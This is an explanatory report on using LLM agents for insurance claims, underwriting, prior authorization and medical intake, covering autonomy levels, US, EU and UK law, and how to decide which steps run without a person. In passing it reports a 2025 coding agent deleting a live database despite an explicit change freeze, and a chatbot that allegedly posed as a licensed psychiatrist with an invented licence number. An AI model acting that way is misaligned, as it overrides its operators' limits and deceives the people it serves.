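# AI agents in insurance claims, underwriting and medical intake: which steps can safely run without a person

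## What these workflows consist of and what an AI agent does in them

Insurance companies decide which risks to take on and at what price (underwriting) and which losses to pay (claims handling). Health insurers also decide whether to cover many treatments before the patient receives them. At intake, clinics and hospitals find out who a patient is and what is wrong, and judge how soon a clinician should see them. Each of these jobs is a series of smaller steps, many of them clerical, and insurers and health providers have begun to hand some of the steps to LLM agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, which reads and writes text) chooses and carries out several steps, using tools such as databases, forms and messages.

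In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates the financial strength of insurers, told US state insurance regulators that agents remained mostly in early pilots. He said most of the deployments he saw were in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions, according to minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC 2026). *Agentic AI In Insurance*, by the analyst firm Forrester, places the early successes slightly closer to the core business, in claims intake, customer service and underwriting triage.

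### The steps of each workflow

A claim opens when the policyholder first reports a loss, a step called the first notice of loss. The insurer then checks coverage: whether the policy was in force on the day, whether it covers this type of loss, and whether an exclusion applies. Severity screening estimates how large or complicated the claim will be, and fraud screening checks for signs that the loss is invented or inflated. Finally, the insurer values the loss and pays or refuses the claim.

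Real procedures branch much more than this. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), an agent took a simulated car-theft claim through a procedure of 55 nodes, from coverage and incident details to a rental car and the valuation. The customer still owed money on the car and asked whether he had gap cover, which pays the difference between a car's value and the loan. The agent found none on his policy, added that policies of his type sometimes include it, and offered to connect him with a senior specialist. Handing a case from the agent to a person is called an escalation.

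Underwriting starts from a submission, meaning the application and whatever documents come with it. Somebody asks for missing data, looks up outside sources, applies the insurer's risk rules, and ends with a quote, a decline, or a referral to a human underwriter. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, built a prototype for commercial property and motor policies and estimated where the time goes in a typical 40-minute submission:

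| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading documents and pulling out fields | 10 |
| Looking up driving records, flood maps, carrier safety records and business credit | 15 |
| Checking compliance rules | 10 |
| Writing up the audit record | 5 |

The underwriter's own judgment of the risk barely appears in that table. This is the usual argument for automating the work that comes before the decision but not the decision itself.

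In prior authorization, a health insurer must approve a treatment before the plan will cover it. As with a claim, the insurer checks whether the patient is insured, whether the plan includes the treatment, and whether the medical records meet the criteria. But a refusal may leave the patient without the treatment, rather than leaving somebody with a bill as a refused claim does. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* lists prior authorization and claims adjudication among the uses of AI that health insurers reported to regulators in a survey. The survey counted AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many insurers use agents.

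Medical intake is the collection of a patient's details, complaint and history before a clinician sees them. The steps are booking, an identity check, the history (symptoms, when they began, medicines and allergies), a judgment of urgency, and a note for the clinician. The patient gets a place in the queue or advice to go elsewhere, and the note influences the consultation. Intake involves no decision to pay or refuse anything.

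### What the agent does at each turn

An agent works in a loop. On each turn, the program gives the language model its instructions, the documents received so far, the results of earlier steps and a description of the available tools. The model then either requests a tool, specifying the inputs, or gives a final answer. If it requests a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer, when the case goes to a person, or when a stopping condition is met, such as a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *ReAct* (2022) introduced an early form of this pattern, in which the model alternates between written reasoning, which changes nothing outside the model, and actions, which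 return an observation.

*Introducing Axlerod* (2026) describes a small working example, a chatbot for the independent (human) agents who sell policies for Safety Insurance, a US insurer. The language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has three tools, which search for a policy, fetch a policy's details and search the documentation. When a human agent asks a question, the model requests a lookup, the software performs it and returns the data, and the model uses that data to write its reply. The tools can only read data, so a mistake by the model can only produce a wrong answer. If the model also had a tool that issued payments, a mistake could lose money. Restricting the model's tools is one kind of guardrail, which is any control outside the model's own judgment that limits what the agent may see, say or do.

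These systems vary in how much the model decides. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance fixes the path, from agents, where the model directs its own process. Much of what insurers' engineers call agentic is close to a fixed workflow. Singh and Bhowmick's prototype has 13 nodes in a set graph with three branch points, and code decides what follows the compliance check. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) state in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* that they use "agentic" narrowly, for a system that organizes defined steps: retrieve the relevant guidelines, check for missing facts, consult outside data, apply the rules, and review the result. A fixed path is easier to test, but a model that directs its own process copes better with unforeseen claims. Anthropic warns that this freedom brings higher costs and a potential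 for compounding errors.

### How agents differ from rules and from predictive models

Insurers automated decisions long before language models existed, and the older tools still run in the same workflows. One of these tools, the rule engine, applies conditions that people wrote beforehand and can use only the facts in its input fields. Given the same input, a rule returns the same result every time, and anyone can read it to see why. For example, one of the ten rules in Singh and Bhowmick's prototype stops any commercial motor submission in which a driver has two or more major violations within three years. This rule is also a hard stop, which is a fixed rule in ordinary code that blocks an action regardless of the language model's output.

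A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to produce a score, a class or an estimate, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. It takes no action itself, so a fraud score of 0.82 leads to an investigation only if a person or a rule triggers one. The model makes some errors, and its error rate can rise as new cases become less like the ones it was trained on.

An agent's particular strength is handling text. Richardson and colleagues say a rule engine suits known logic once the facts are available, while a language model helps when the facts are buried in a business description or an underwriter's notes. For example, if a bakery owner writes halfway through an application that the bakery delivers by van at weekends, a rule about delivery risks can work only after something has turned that sentence into a field. However, an agent's output can differ between runs and can state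 a wrong fact in confident prose. Unlike a score, an agent can also trigger a payment or a letter. Imsirovic told the regulators that these risks accumulate, since an agent may have the problems of predictive and generative systems along with new ones about permissions and actions. He added that a predictive model in a badly run claims department can do more damage than a well-contained agent, so the label alone does not determine how much is at stake.

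In practice, one workflow often combines all of them. The agent reads the documents, calls a fraud model as one of its tools, and meets a hard stop before it can pay. Press and vendors tend to call all these components AI, which makes the record harder to interpret. Among the examples in *LLMs and Agentic AI in Insurance Decision-Making* (Hill, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual replaced as many as 30 claims assessors with IBM's Watson before modern language models existed, and still had a person sign off every claim. Tractable's vehicle-damage estimates rest mainly on image-recognition networks. Neither example is much evidence of how an LLM agent would perform. US regulators make a similar distinction. *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the draft questionnaire for examiners now lets them leave out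 rule-based systems and fixed formulas.

### Autonomy levels

Scales of automation predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation are a better-known descendant. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four levels are enough for claims, applications and intake, where what matters is who decides the case. The last column gives the nearest term in the NAIC's draft definitions.

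| Level | The agent | The person | NAIC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepares material | Decides, with no proposed answer | Support |
| 2 | Recommends | Decides every case | Augmentation |
| 3 | Decides within set limits and escalates the rest | Decides the escalated cases | Automation, inside the limits |
| 4 | Decides every case | Decides none | Automation |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can keep a very capable agent at a low level by making it consult someone before each action, while a less capable agent can run at a high level if its task is simple. A better model therefore doesn't move a step up the table unless someone decides to move it.

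The levels apply to individual steps, so saying that an insurer's claims process "is at level 3" means very little. A survey of US motor insurers that the regulators' association, NAIC, published in 2022, before agents were in use, found that automation already varied by step within a single workflow. Models tended to automate the assignment of claims to staff, but tended to advise a person on the settlement amount. For the referral of suspicious claims, insurers described a mixture of advice and plain information. Imsirovic says that the level of approval for agents should also depend on the action, because looking something up differs from changing coverage or issuing a payment.

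### One claim, step by step

In an invented example, a British household policy begins on 15 March 2026. On 3 April a washing-machine hose bursts and ruins a kitchen floor. The policyholder writes to her insurer that evening and attaches photographs, a plumber's invoice and a builder's estimate of £2,100.

The agent reads the message, opens a claim, fills in the date, cause and rooms, and asks whether the water is now off, the one detail she left out. It opens a claim for everyone who reports a loss, so first notice of loss runs at level 4. Next it looks up the policy, which was in force on 3 April and covers escape of water with an excess of £250 (the part the customer pays). The coverage step runs at level 3 under an approve-only rule, which means the agent may confirm cover where the record is clear but must escalate any case where cover seems to be lacking.

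For screening, the agent calls two predictive models. One estimates the cost at £1,900 and the other returns a fraud score of 0.08. Under the insurer's rule, claims below £5,000 with a score below 0.30 continue, and the others go to a specialist. This step is also at level 3. Valuation is at level 2 here. The agent notices that the £2,100 repair estimate includes £210 for a cupboard that looks dry in the photographs. It recommends paying £2,100 less the £210 and the £250 excess, or £1,640. An adjuster, the employee who settles claims, looks at the photographs and agrees. The agent then drafts a letter explaining the sum, which the adjuster edits and sends (level 1). Finally, the agent issues the payment at level 3, with a hard stop that blocks any amount other than the one the adjuster approved.

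The claim took an afternoon, and a person acted on it at two points, so it does not count as straight-through processing, which means handling a case from start to finish with no human action. A single step at level 1 or 2 rules that out, even if the rest are automatic.

### Two directions of error, and how an early mistake travels

Each of these decisions can go wrong in two ways. An insurer that pays a claim it should have refused loses money, and the recipient has little reason to complain. If it refuses a valid claim, the policyholder may be unable to pay for repairs. In underwriting, the insurer can accept a bad risk or turn away a sound applicant. In prior authorization, it can approve a needless treatment, or deny or delay a necessary one. In medical intake, the worse mistake is usually under-triage, which means judging a case less urgent than it is. Over-triage uses up appointments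 that sicker patients need.

A single accuracy figure does not show whether a system wrongly pays claims or wrongly refuses them. If 90 of 100 claims deserve payment, a system that pays all 100 is 90% accurate and makes ten wrong payments. A system that refuses the ten bad claims but also ten good ones is 90% accurate too. Singh and Bhowmick report that their prototype decided 70% of 20 test scenarios correctly, with every hard-stop case right and all six errors among the softer rules. The percentage alone does not show whether those errors favoured the applicant or the insurer.

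An error in one step can also affect every step after it. In the burst hose example, the plumber might have dated his invoice 03/04/26, meaning 3 April, and the agent might have read it in the American order, as 4 March. The policy lookup would then find no policy in force on that date. The fraud score would rise, because the loss would appear to have happened eleven days before the customer bought her cover, which is a classic warning sign. If the agent also drafted the refusal, it would write a clear letter that cited the right clause but the wrong date. Checking the later steps one by one would find nothing wrong, because each handled its input correctly. The same mistake could also lead the insurer to pay for a loss that happened on 4 March, before the cover began, if the agent read the date as 3 April.

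The escalation rule at the coverage step would have sent this claim to a person. That person would have caught the wrong date only by opening the invoice, because the agent's summary has the same error.

Hard stops do not fix this, because they depend on data from earlier steps. Singh and Bhowmick trace one submission from a courier firm whose main driver has three serious violations. The code compares that number with the limit of 2 and stops the application, and no language model can overrule it. But a language model extracted the 3 from the application form. The prototype also looks up a simulated driving record, but it uses the result in a risk score, not in the hard stop. If the model had extracted a 1, this rule would have let the driver through. The designers acknowledge the weakness and plan to have the rules use verified outside data.

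*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) raises the same worry about insurance pricing, where one agent's error could pass into later stages and be hard to detect. Small error rates at each step add up over a long chain. Imsirovic also pointed to speed, because an agent can carry a mistake through several steps before anyone has a chance to look.

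## What the law keeps for a person

Several statutes reserve particular decisions for people, so a deployer cannot freely choose the autonomy level of every step. The strictest concern refusals of medical treatment. Much less law covers claims for damage to homes and cars, and most of it requires insurers to give reasons and keep records. Very little of the law is specific to LLM agents. California's statute on treatment refusals, for instance, covers any algorithm or software tool, so it applies to an old rule engine as much as to a new agent. The rules below are current as of late November 2026.

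### Refusals of treatment under Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. Since January 2024, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has expressly allowed these plans to use algorithms in coverage decisions. But the plan must decide whether a treatment is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department explains in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

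A clinician also has to review refusals. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, applies whenever a plan expects to issue a "partially or fully adverse" decision on medical necessity. A physician or other suitable professional with a current licence and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria must review the case before the plan issues the decision. If a doctor requests 20 physiotherapy sessions and an agent approves 12, the software may record an approval. But the plan has refused eight sessions, which makes the decision partially adverse, so a clinician must review it first.

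The same regulation also treats a failure to answer in time as a coverage decision if the delay would harm the patient's health. An agent that never refuses a request but keeps asking for more documents can therefore still produce a decision that the patient may appeal.

In an example quoted in WHCA's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule*, CMS says a Medicare Advantage plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone. Someone must reassess the patient's condition before the plan sends the notice of termination.

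The regulation does not restrict approvals, so a plan can run them at level 3 under an approve-only rule. It also does not require a clinician to review refusals on other grounds, such as the patient not being a member of the plan. It sets no minimum time for the review, although several lawsuits over denials allege that reviewers barely looked at the cases. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), CMS declined to add further AI safeguards in its Medicare Advantage rule for 2026 and left them to future rulemaking. Traditional Medicare has its own trial of AI-assisted review, called WISeR.

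### State laws on denials

State legislatures have gone further and acted faster. DLA Piper (2024) summarises three main rules in California's SB 1120, which has been in force since January 2025. Only a licensed physician or healthcare professional may determine medical necessity. No AI, algorithm or software tool may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision must be based on the patient's own records, never solely on group data.

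RISE counts more than a dozen states with rules on AI in coverage decisions. The table gives the main rule in nine of them. The dates come from RISE and, for the 2026 laws, from Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

| State | In force | Main rule on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity |
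| Texas (SB 815) | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, even partly |
| Washington (SB 5395) | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny on medical necessity |
| Iowa (HF 2635) | 1 July 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Minnesota | 25 August 2026 | AI alone may not deny |
| Alabama (SB 63) | 1 October 2026 | AI alone may not deny |
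| Colorado (HB 1139) | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional must review a denial before it goes out |
| Georgia (SB 444) | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer must take part in the review before any refusal |
| Utah (SB 319) | 1 January 2027 | The person who refuses must use independent medical judgment |

These laws are similar, but their exact wording affects how an agent can be designed. Suppose an agent reads a request for a knee scan, finds no record of the six weeks of physiotherapy that the criteria require, and recommends refusal to a doctor, who agrees. Iowa's "sole basis" test allows this if the doctor really makes the decision. Utah's law is harder to satisfy. It bars the doctor from relying solely on recommendations from any other source, and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reads that phrase as covering an AI's recommendation.

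The same design is legally doubtful in Texas. The American Medical Association quotes the statute as barring an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but allowing software for administrative support and fraud detection. On a plain reading, an agent that proposes a refusal is partly making it. The cautious design there is level 1, in which the agent gathers the records and marks which criteria they address, and the doctor reviews them without a proposed answer.

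The law restricts AI approvals much less than denials. The Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) states that health plans may use AI to process and approve requests under certain conditions. Iowa allows AI to do the initial review. California may be stricter, because its rule that only a clinician may determine medical necessity could, read literally, cover approvals as well as denials. An insurer planning automatic approvals there should get that point settled first. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the statute, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), calls the software "decision support tools".

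Several states attach requirements to the human decision. In Washington, the reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. If the plan denies the request, it must tell the patient the reviewer's credentials. The plan must also report each year the share of its denials that were AI-assisted. Alabama requires plans to disclose their use of AI and to certify every year that the AI does not rely on group datasets, does not discriminate and is periodically checked for accuracy (Holland & Knight, 2026).

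Two states have set rules for downcoding, in which an insurer pays for completed treatment at a cheaper billing code than the one the provider submitted. Since 1 July 2026 Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding on the basis of AI alone, without a healthcare professional's review of the medical record. It also bars providers from using AI to submit claims that no provider or billing professional has reviewed, one of the few rules here that restrict the party making the claim. Illinois will require human review of every downcoding decision from January 2028.

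State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which leaves a large gap. A federal benefits law, ERISA, governs those plans. Its claims regulation requires the plan to consult a health professional when a worker appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but it has no equivalent of SB 1120 for the first decision.

### Other insurance decisions in the United States

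For property and motor insurance, the main texts come from the NAIC, the regulators' association. Its model bulletin of December 2023 says that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and asks insurers to keep a written programme covering governance, testing and vendors. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that roughly half the states have adopted it. The bulletin does not require a person to make any particular decision, but it lists the extent of human involvement among the factors insurers should consider when deciding how strong their controls need to be.

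Existing law limits what an agent may do. Most states have unfair-claims statutes, modelled on an NAIC text, that prohibit an insurer from refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation and require it to explain a refusal. If software misread the date on the plumber's ambiguous invoice and refused the claim without asking the policyholder, the refusal could breach the investigation requirement, as could the same refusal by a careless adjuster. Many states also license claims adjusters, but the licensing statutes were written with people in mind and leave unclear how much of the job software may do. In underwriting, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to tell an applicant when it declines cover or charges more because of a credit report.

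In March 2026, twelve states began trying out the NAIC's AI evaluation tool, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to The Legal 500, version 7.0 includes questions for regulators to consider about whether a human reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and the experience to judge the tool, and whether override and escalation rates show that the review works. It also pairs questions with requests for documents, so that an insurer cannot simply describe its controls. The working group planned to present this version for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November. The supplement creates no new duty to have a human reviewer, but an insurer that relies on one should expect to show how often that person disagreed with the tool.

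*NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that a presentation at the NAIC's August meeting named five considerations in judging the risk of an AI system, including its degree of autonomy and whether the insurer can reconstruct what it did. Reconstruction is harder for an agent that chooses its own steps than for a rule engine.

Colorado's binding Regulation 10-1-1 covers external consumer data (such as credit scores or shopping habits) and the algorithms that use it. It first applied to life insurers, and the state extended it to private motor and health insurers from 15 October 2025. Those insurers must have documented principles for governing these systems and, since 1 July 2026, must show evidence of compliance when the regulator asks, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework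 Regulation* (2025). The regulation does not cover household insurance. California may add its own rules. Its insurance department is collecting views on AI safeguards and has called a public workshop for 15 December 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards* (2026).

### Attempts to override state law

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so insurers cannot count on President Trump's order of December 2025 to remove the state denial laws. The order directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that the department considers too burdensome. The department has acted once, in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general AI act. A federal court suspended enforcement of the act, and in May the state replaced it with a much narrower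 law. The lawsuit did not concern SB 1120 or the other denial laws.

Congress could override these state laws, but the main bipartisan proposal would leave them standing. The draft Great American AI Act, released in June, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Manatt Health notes that it expressly excludes laws on the use of AI, which include the denial laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival draft would also pre-empt state AI laws. The NAIC opposes any federal override that would weaken state supervision of insurers. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve the states' authority to protect consumers, as PYMNTS reported in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. For now, deployers have to comply with the state laws as written.

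### Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies across industries, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a large claim or an application for cover would normally qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An insurer relying on the contract or consent exception must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception, so anyone relying on it should check the current wording.

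The rule for health data is stricter. An insurer may use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. This affects life insurance applications with a medical questionnaire and travel claims for a broken leg.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act comes close to an approve-only rule. It permits a solely automated decision under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the customer's request. It also permits solely automated decisions that apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if the insurer does not grant the request in full, the customer can ask for a person to intervene.

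A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an employee gives the final approval. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if an insurer's staff almost always refuse claims with a fraud score above 0.30, the score may count as an automated decision even though a person signs each letter.

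The burst hose claim was made in Britain, which has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an insurer may generally let software alone make significant decisions if it tells the customer and lets them respond, have a person intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to health data. The agent could lawfully have refused the burst hose claim on these terms, but the insurer only allowed it to approve claims.

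The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. The list includes emergency patient triage and the risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include property or motor insurance, or the handling of private insurance claims, even health claims. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027.

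Even then, the Act will not require a person to decide every case. A high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. A level 3 design could meet all of these requirements.

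The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025 that covers the insurance uses left out of the high-risk list. The opinion explains how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI. EIOPA expects human oversight, explainable outcomes and records, in proportion to the risk. The opinion creates no new obligations and does not require a person to make any particular decision.

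### When intake software becomes medical practice

A medical intake agent that asks about chest pain can go from collecting answers to interpreting them, which can make it a medical device under the law.

In the United States, software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded administrative software, such as appointment scheduling and billing. It also excluded some software that supports clinicians, but this software must not analyse medical images or signals, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently check the basis for them. An agent that writes up a patient's history for a nurse probably falls outside device law. An agent that suggests an urgency category to the nurse may also fall outside it if she can see the reasons and has time to check them, which is difficult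 in a busy emergency department.

An agent that gives its judgment directly to the patient cannot use the exclusion for clinicians' software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it will not enforce device rules against simple symptom checklists that list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor, but a language model that questions a patient freely and then advises her to stay at home does much more than that. Patient-facing software can still get FDA clearance. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for a product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medicine doses within limits set by their own clinician, which is level 3 in the terms used here. Manatt Health describes it as the first cleared software device to use a patient-facing language model.

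The EU draws a similar boundary but has no equivalent exclusion for software that a clinician can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device of at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For AI devices that need such an assessment, the AI Act's high-risk duties begin on 2 August 2028.

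American states make it an offence to diagnose or treat individual patients without a licence, and clearance as a medical device does not give software one. A licence requires training and examination, and a board can revoke it, so the patient has someone to hold responsible. These laws do not cover general information, so an agent may tell a patient that chest pain can signal a heart attack and that she should call an ambulance. If it tells her that she has bronchitis and should take amoxicillin, it is diagnosing and treating her, which the state reserves for licensed professionals.

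How these laws apply to an AI company is still uncertain. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and invented a licence number. The state accuses the company itself of practising medicine without a licence, and under that theory it does not need to prove that any patient was harmed. No court has ruled on the claim. Colorado and Maine have passed laws that let psychotherapy professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary support but do not let them leave therapeutic decisions to it. The American College of Surgeons (2026) reported in January that Delaware's House had passed a bill that would bar AI agents from holding a nurse's or doctor's licence. Legislatures in Idaho and Iowa considered creating a new licence for autonomous AI providers but adjourned without passing it. Utah is testing AI prescription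 renewals under a special agreement.

For the conversation itself, the law usually requires notice that AI is involved. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. The clinic must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read the message first. The AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

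### Where the law is silent

Most of these rules restrict refusals far more than approvals. That suits coverage decisions, but it gives patients little protection at intake, where the main danger is under-triage.

The law does little to keep a person involved in several important steps. No American rule described here requires that a person, rather than an agent, deny a household or motor claim or tell a patient that her plan excludes a treatment. Fraud screening is mostly not covered either, even though a referral can delay a valid claim for weeks. None of the denial laws above limits how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour. They govern the final decision, so an agent can misread a record at the first step and give the clinician a wrong summary without anyone breaking a rule on who decides.

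| Step | Jurisdiction | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or reducing treatment on medical necessity | Medicare Advantage; the nine states above | Human decision, with a clinician |
| Approving treatment in full | Medicare Advantage; Washington; Iowa | Records only |
| Refusing treatment because the patient is not a plan member | Medicare Advantage | Notice, with a right of appeal |
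| Downcoding a provider's claim with AI | Indiana; Illinois from 2028 | Human decision |
| Refusing a household or motor claim | Most US states | Notice of the reasons, and records |
| Refusing a claim or application by software alone | EU; UK | Notice, and a human on request; stricter limits for health data |
| Pricing life or health cover | EU, from 2 December 2027 | Human oversight of the system, notice and records |
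| Using outside consumer data in life, motor or health insurance | Colorado | Records only |
| Declining or charging more because of a credit report | US | Notice |
| Sending patients AI-written clinical messages | California | Notice, and a human on request, unless a clinician read the message first |
| Emergency patient triage | EU, from 2 December 2027 | Human oversight of the system, notice and records; device rules may also apply |
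| Giving an individual diagnosis or treatment plan | US states | Human decision, by a licensed professional |

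## Choosing which steps can run without a person

The law fixes the autonomy level of only some steps, and the deployer has to choose it for the rest. The deployer should choose a level for each action rather than each step, because one step can lead to very different actions. Deciding a claim, for example, ends in a payment or a refusal, and these may need different levels even though the same agent reads the same documents for both. The deployer lists every action the agent could take, sets aside those that the law reserves for a person, and asks five questions about each of the others.

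### The five questions

Whether a step can safely run without a person depends partly on whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automating software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". It describes a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. The data survived only because the platform had kept a snapshot. An insurer can build in similar protection, for instance by holding every automatic payment until the next morning. Medical advice is harder to undo. If a clinic takes two hours to correct its advice to a patient having a stroke, the patient's treatment is delayed by those two hours.

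Is there a cap on the loss? A payment limit can set one, and Allianz uses such limits (see "Property, motor and pet claims"). The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, gives payments above a preset amount as an example of where an agent should need human approval. The insurer needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each case, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads one garage's invoices, it may misread all of them, and 300 wrong payments of £900 come to £270,000. If nobody can undo an action and nothing caps the loss, a person should decide (level 2 or below), whatever the answers to the other questions.

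Whether a step can run without a person depends partly on whether someone will notice its errors. A customer whose new policy has the wrong address on it will probably report it, but a customer who is overpaid by £300 probably won't. If errors stay hidden, the deployer cannot know how often they happen, so Level 3 is acceptable only if a person checks a random sample of the agent's decisions.

The fourth question is who bears the loss. The criteria in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* don't cover this. The omission matters little in software security, where the organisation running the agent usually suffers from the agent's mistakes. But an insurer's mistakes often harm a claimant or a patient, which gives the insurer less reason to look for them. In those cases a person should decide, unless the harm is small and quick to put right.

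Finally, the choice depends on whether an outsider or the deployer could profit from an error. In a 2026 panel reported by Mint, a Salesforce executive gave a change of address as an example of a request that an agent could complete alone. The change is easy to undo, but a thief could use it to divert letters about a life insurance payout, so the identity check matters more than the address form. If the deployer's own financial results improve as errors increase, it should not let the agent decide alone.

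Level 4 suits only actions with good answers to all five questions, such as opening a claim for everyone who reports a loss.

### Four actions compared

Binding a policy, in the third column, means committing the insurer to the cover.

| | Paying a small claim | Refusing a small claim | Binding a commercial policy | Telling a patient to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly; recovering the money takes effort | On paper, by paying later | Only for the future | Not if the patient gets worse |
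| Is there a cap? | Yes, the payment limit | On the claim, but not on the hardship that follows | Only the policy limit, often millions | No |
| Does an error come to light? | Rarely | Only if the claimant appeals | When a loss occurs, perhaps years later | Sometimes, as an emergency |
| Who bears it? | The insurer | The claimant | The insurer | The patient |
| Who profits? | The claimant | The insurer | The applicant, and a broker on commission | The clinic, slightly, through a shorter queue |
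| Highest level | 3, with limits and random checks | 2 | 2 | 2, with a clinician deciding |

The commercial policy shows that a step isn't necessarily safe to run without a person just because the insurer bears its own losses. If an agent overlooks a warehouse's missing sprinklers, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy once someone notices, but it has to pay for any fire before then. An agent could reasonably handle a small standard policy with a low limit at level 3.

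### When review pays for itself

If the insurer bears the loss, it can calculate which payments deserve a reviewer's time. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and r the cost of one review. On average a review prevents a loss of p × c × L, so it pays when

p × c × L > r

For example, if p = 3%, c = 80% and r = £25, the break-even loss is 25 / (0.03 × 0.8), or about £1,040. Reviewing a £400 claim costs £25 and prevents an average loss of £9.60, so the insurer does better to let the agent pay it without review. Reviewing a £3,000 claim prevents an average loss of £72, so it is worth doing.

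All these inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to each one. The calculation assumes that a wrong decision wastes the whole payment. If the typical mistake is to overpay by a fifth, the break-even claim rises to about £5,200. For policies like the warehouse's, suppose that only one binding decision in 1,000 is wrong, but that each wrong one costs the insurer £100,000 on average. A review then prevents £80 of expected loss, so a person should review every such policy.

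Reviewers' accuracy (c) is the hardest input to estimate, and it falls when they have too much to approve. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" by reflex when they get too many requests. If c drops to 40%, the break-even claim doubles to about £2,080, because each review catches fewer errors on average.

A deployer that must meet a fixed reliability target faces the opposite problem, because weaker reviewers force it to review more cases. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how much human review various policies for deploying agents would need. When the assumed success rate of the human reviewers fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

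The sum also treats each error as separate, although a misread date can spoil every later step of a claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews and h is the expected harm from one of them (p × L in the notation above), the average cost per action is

T(a) = r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

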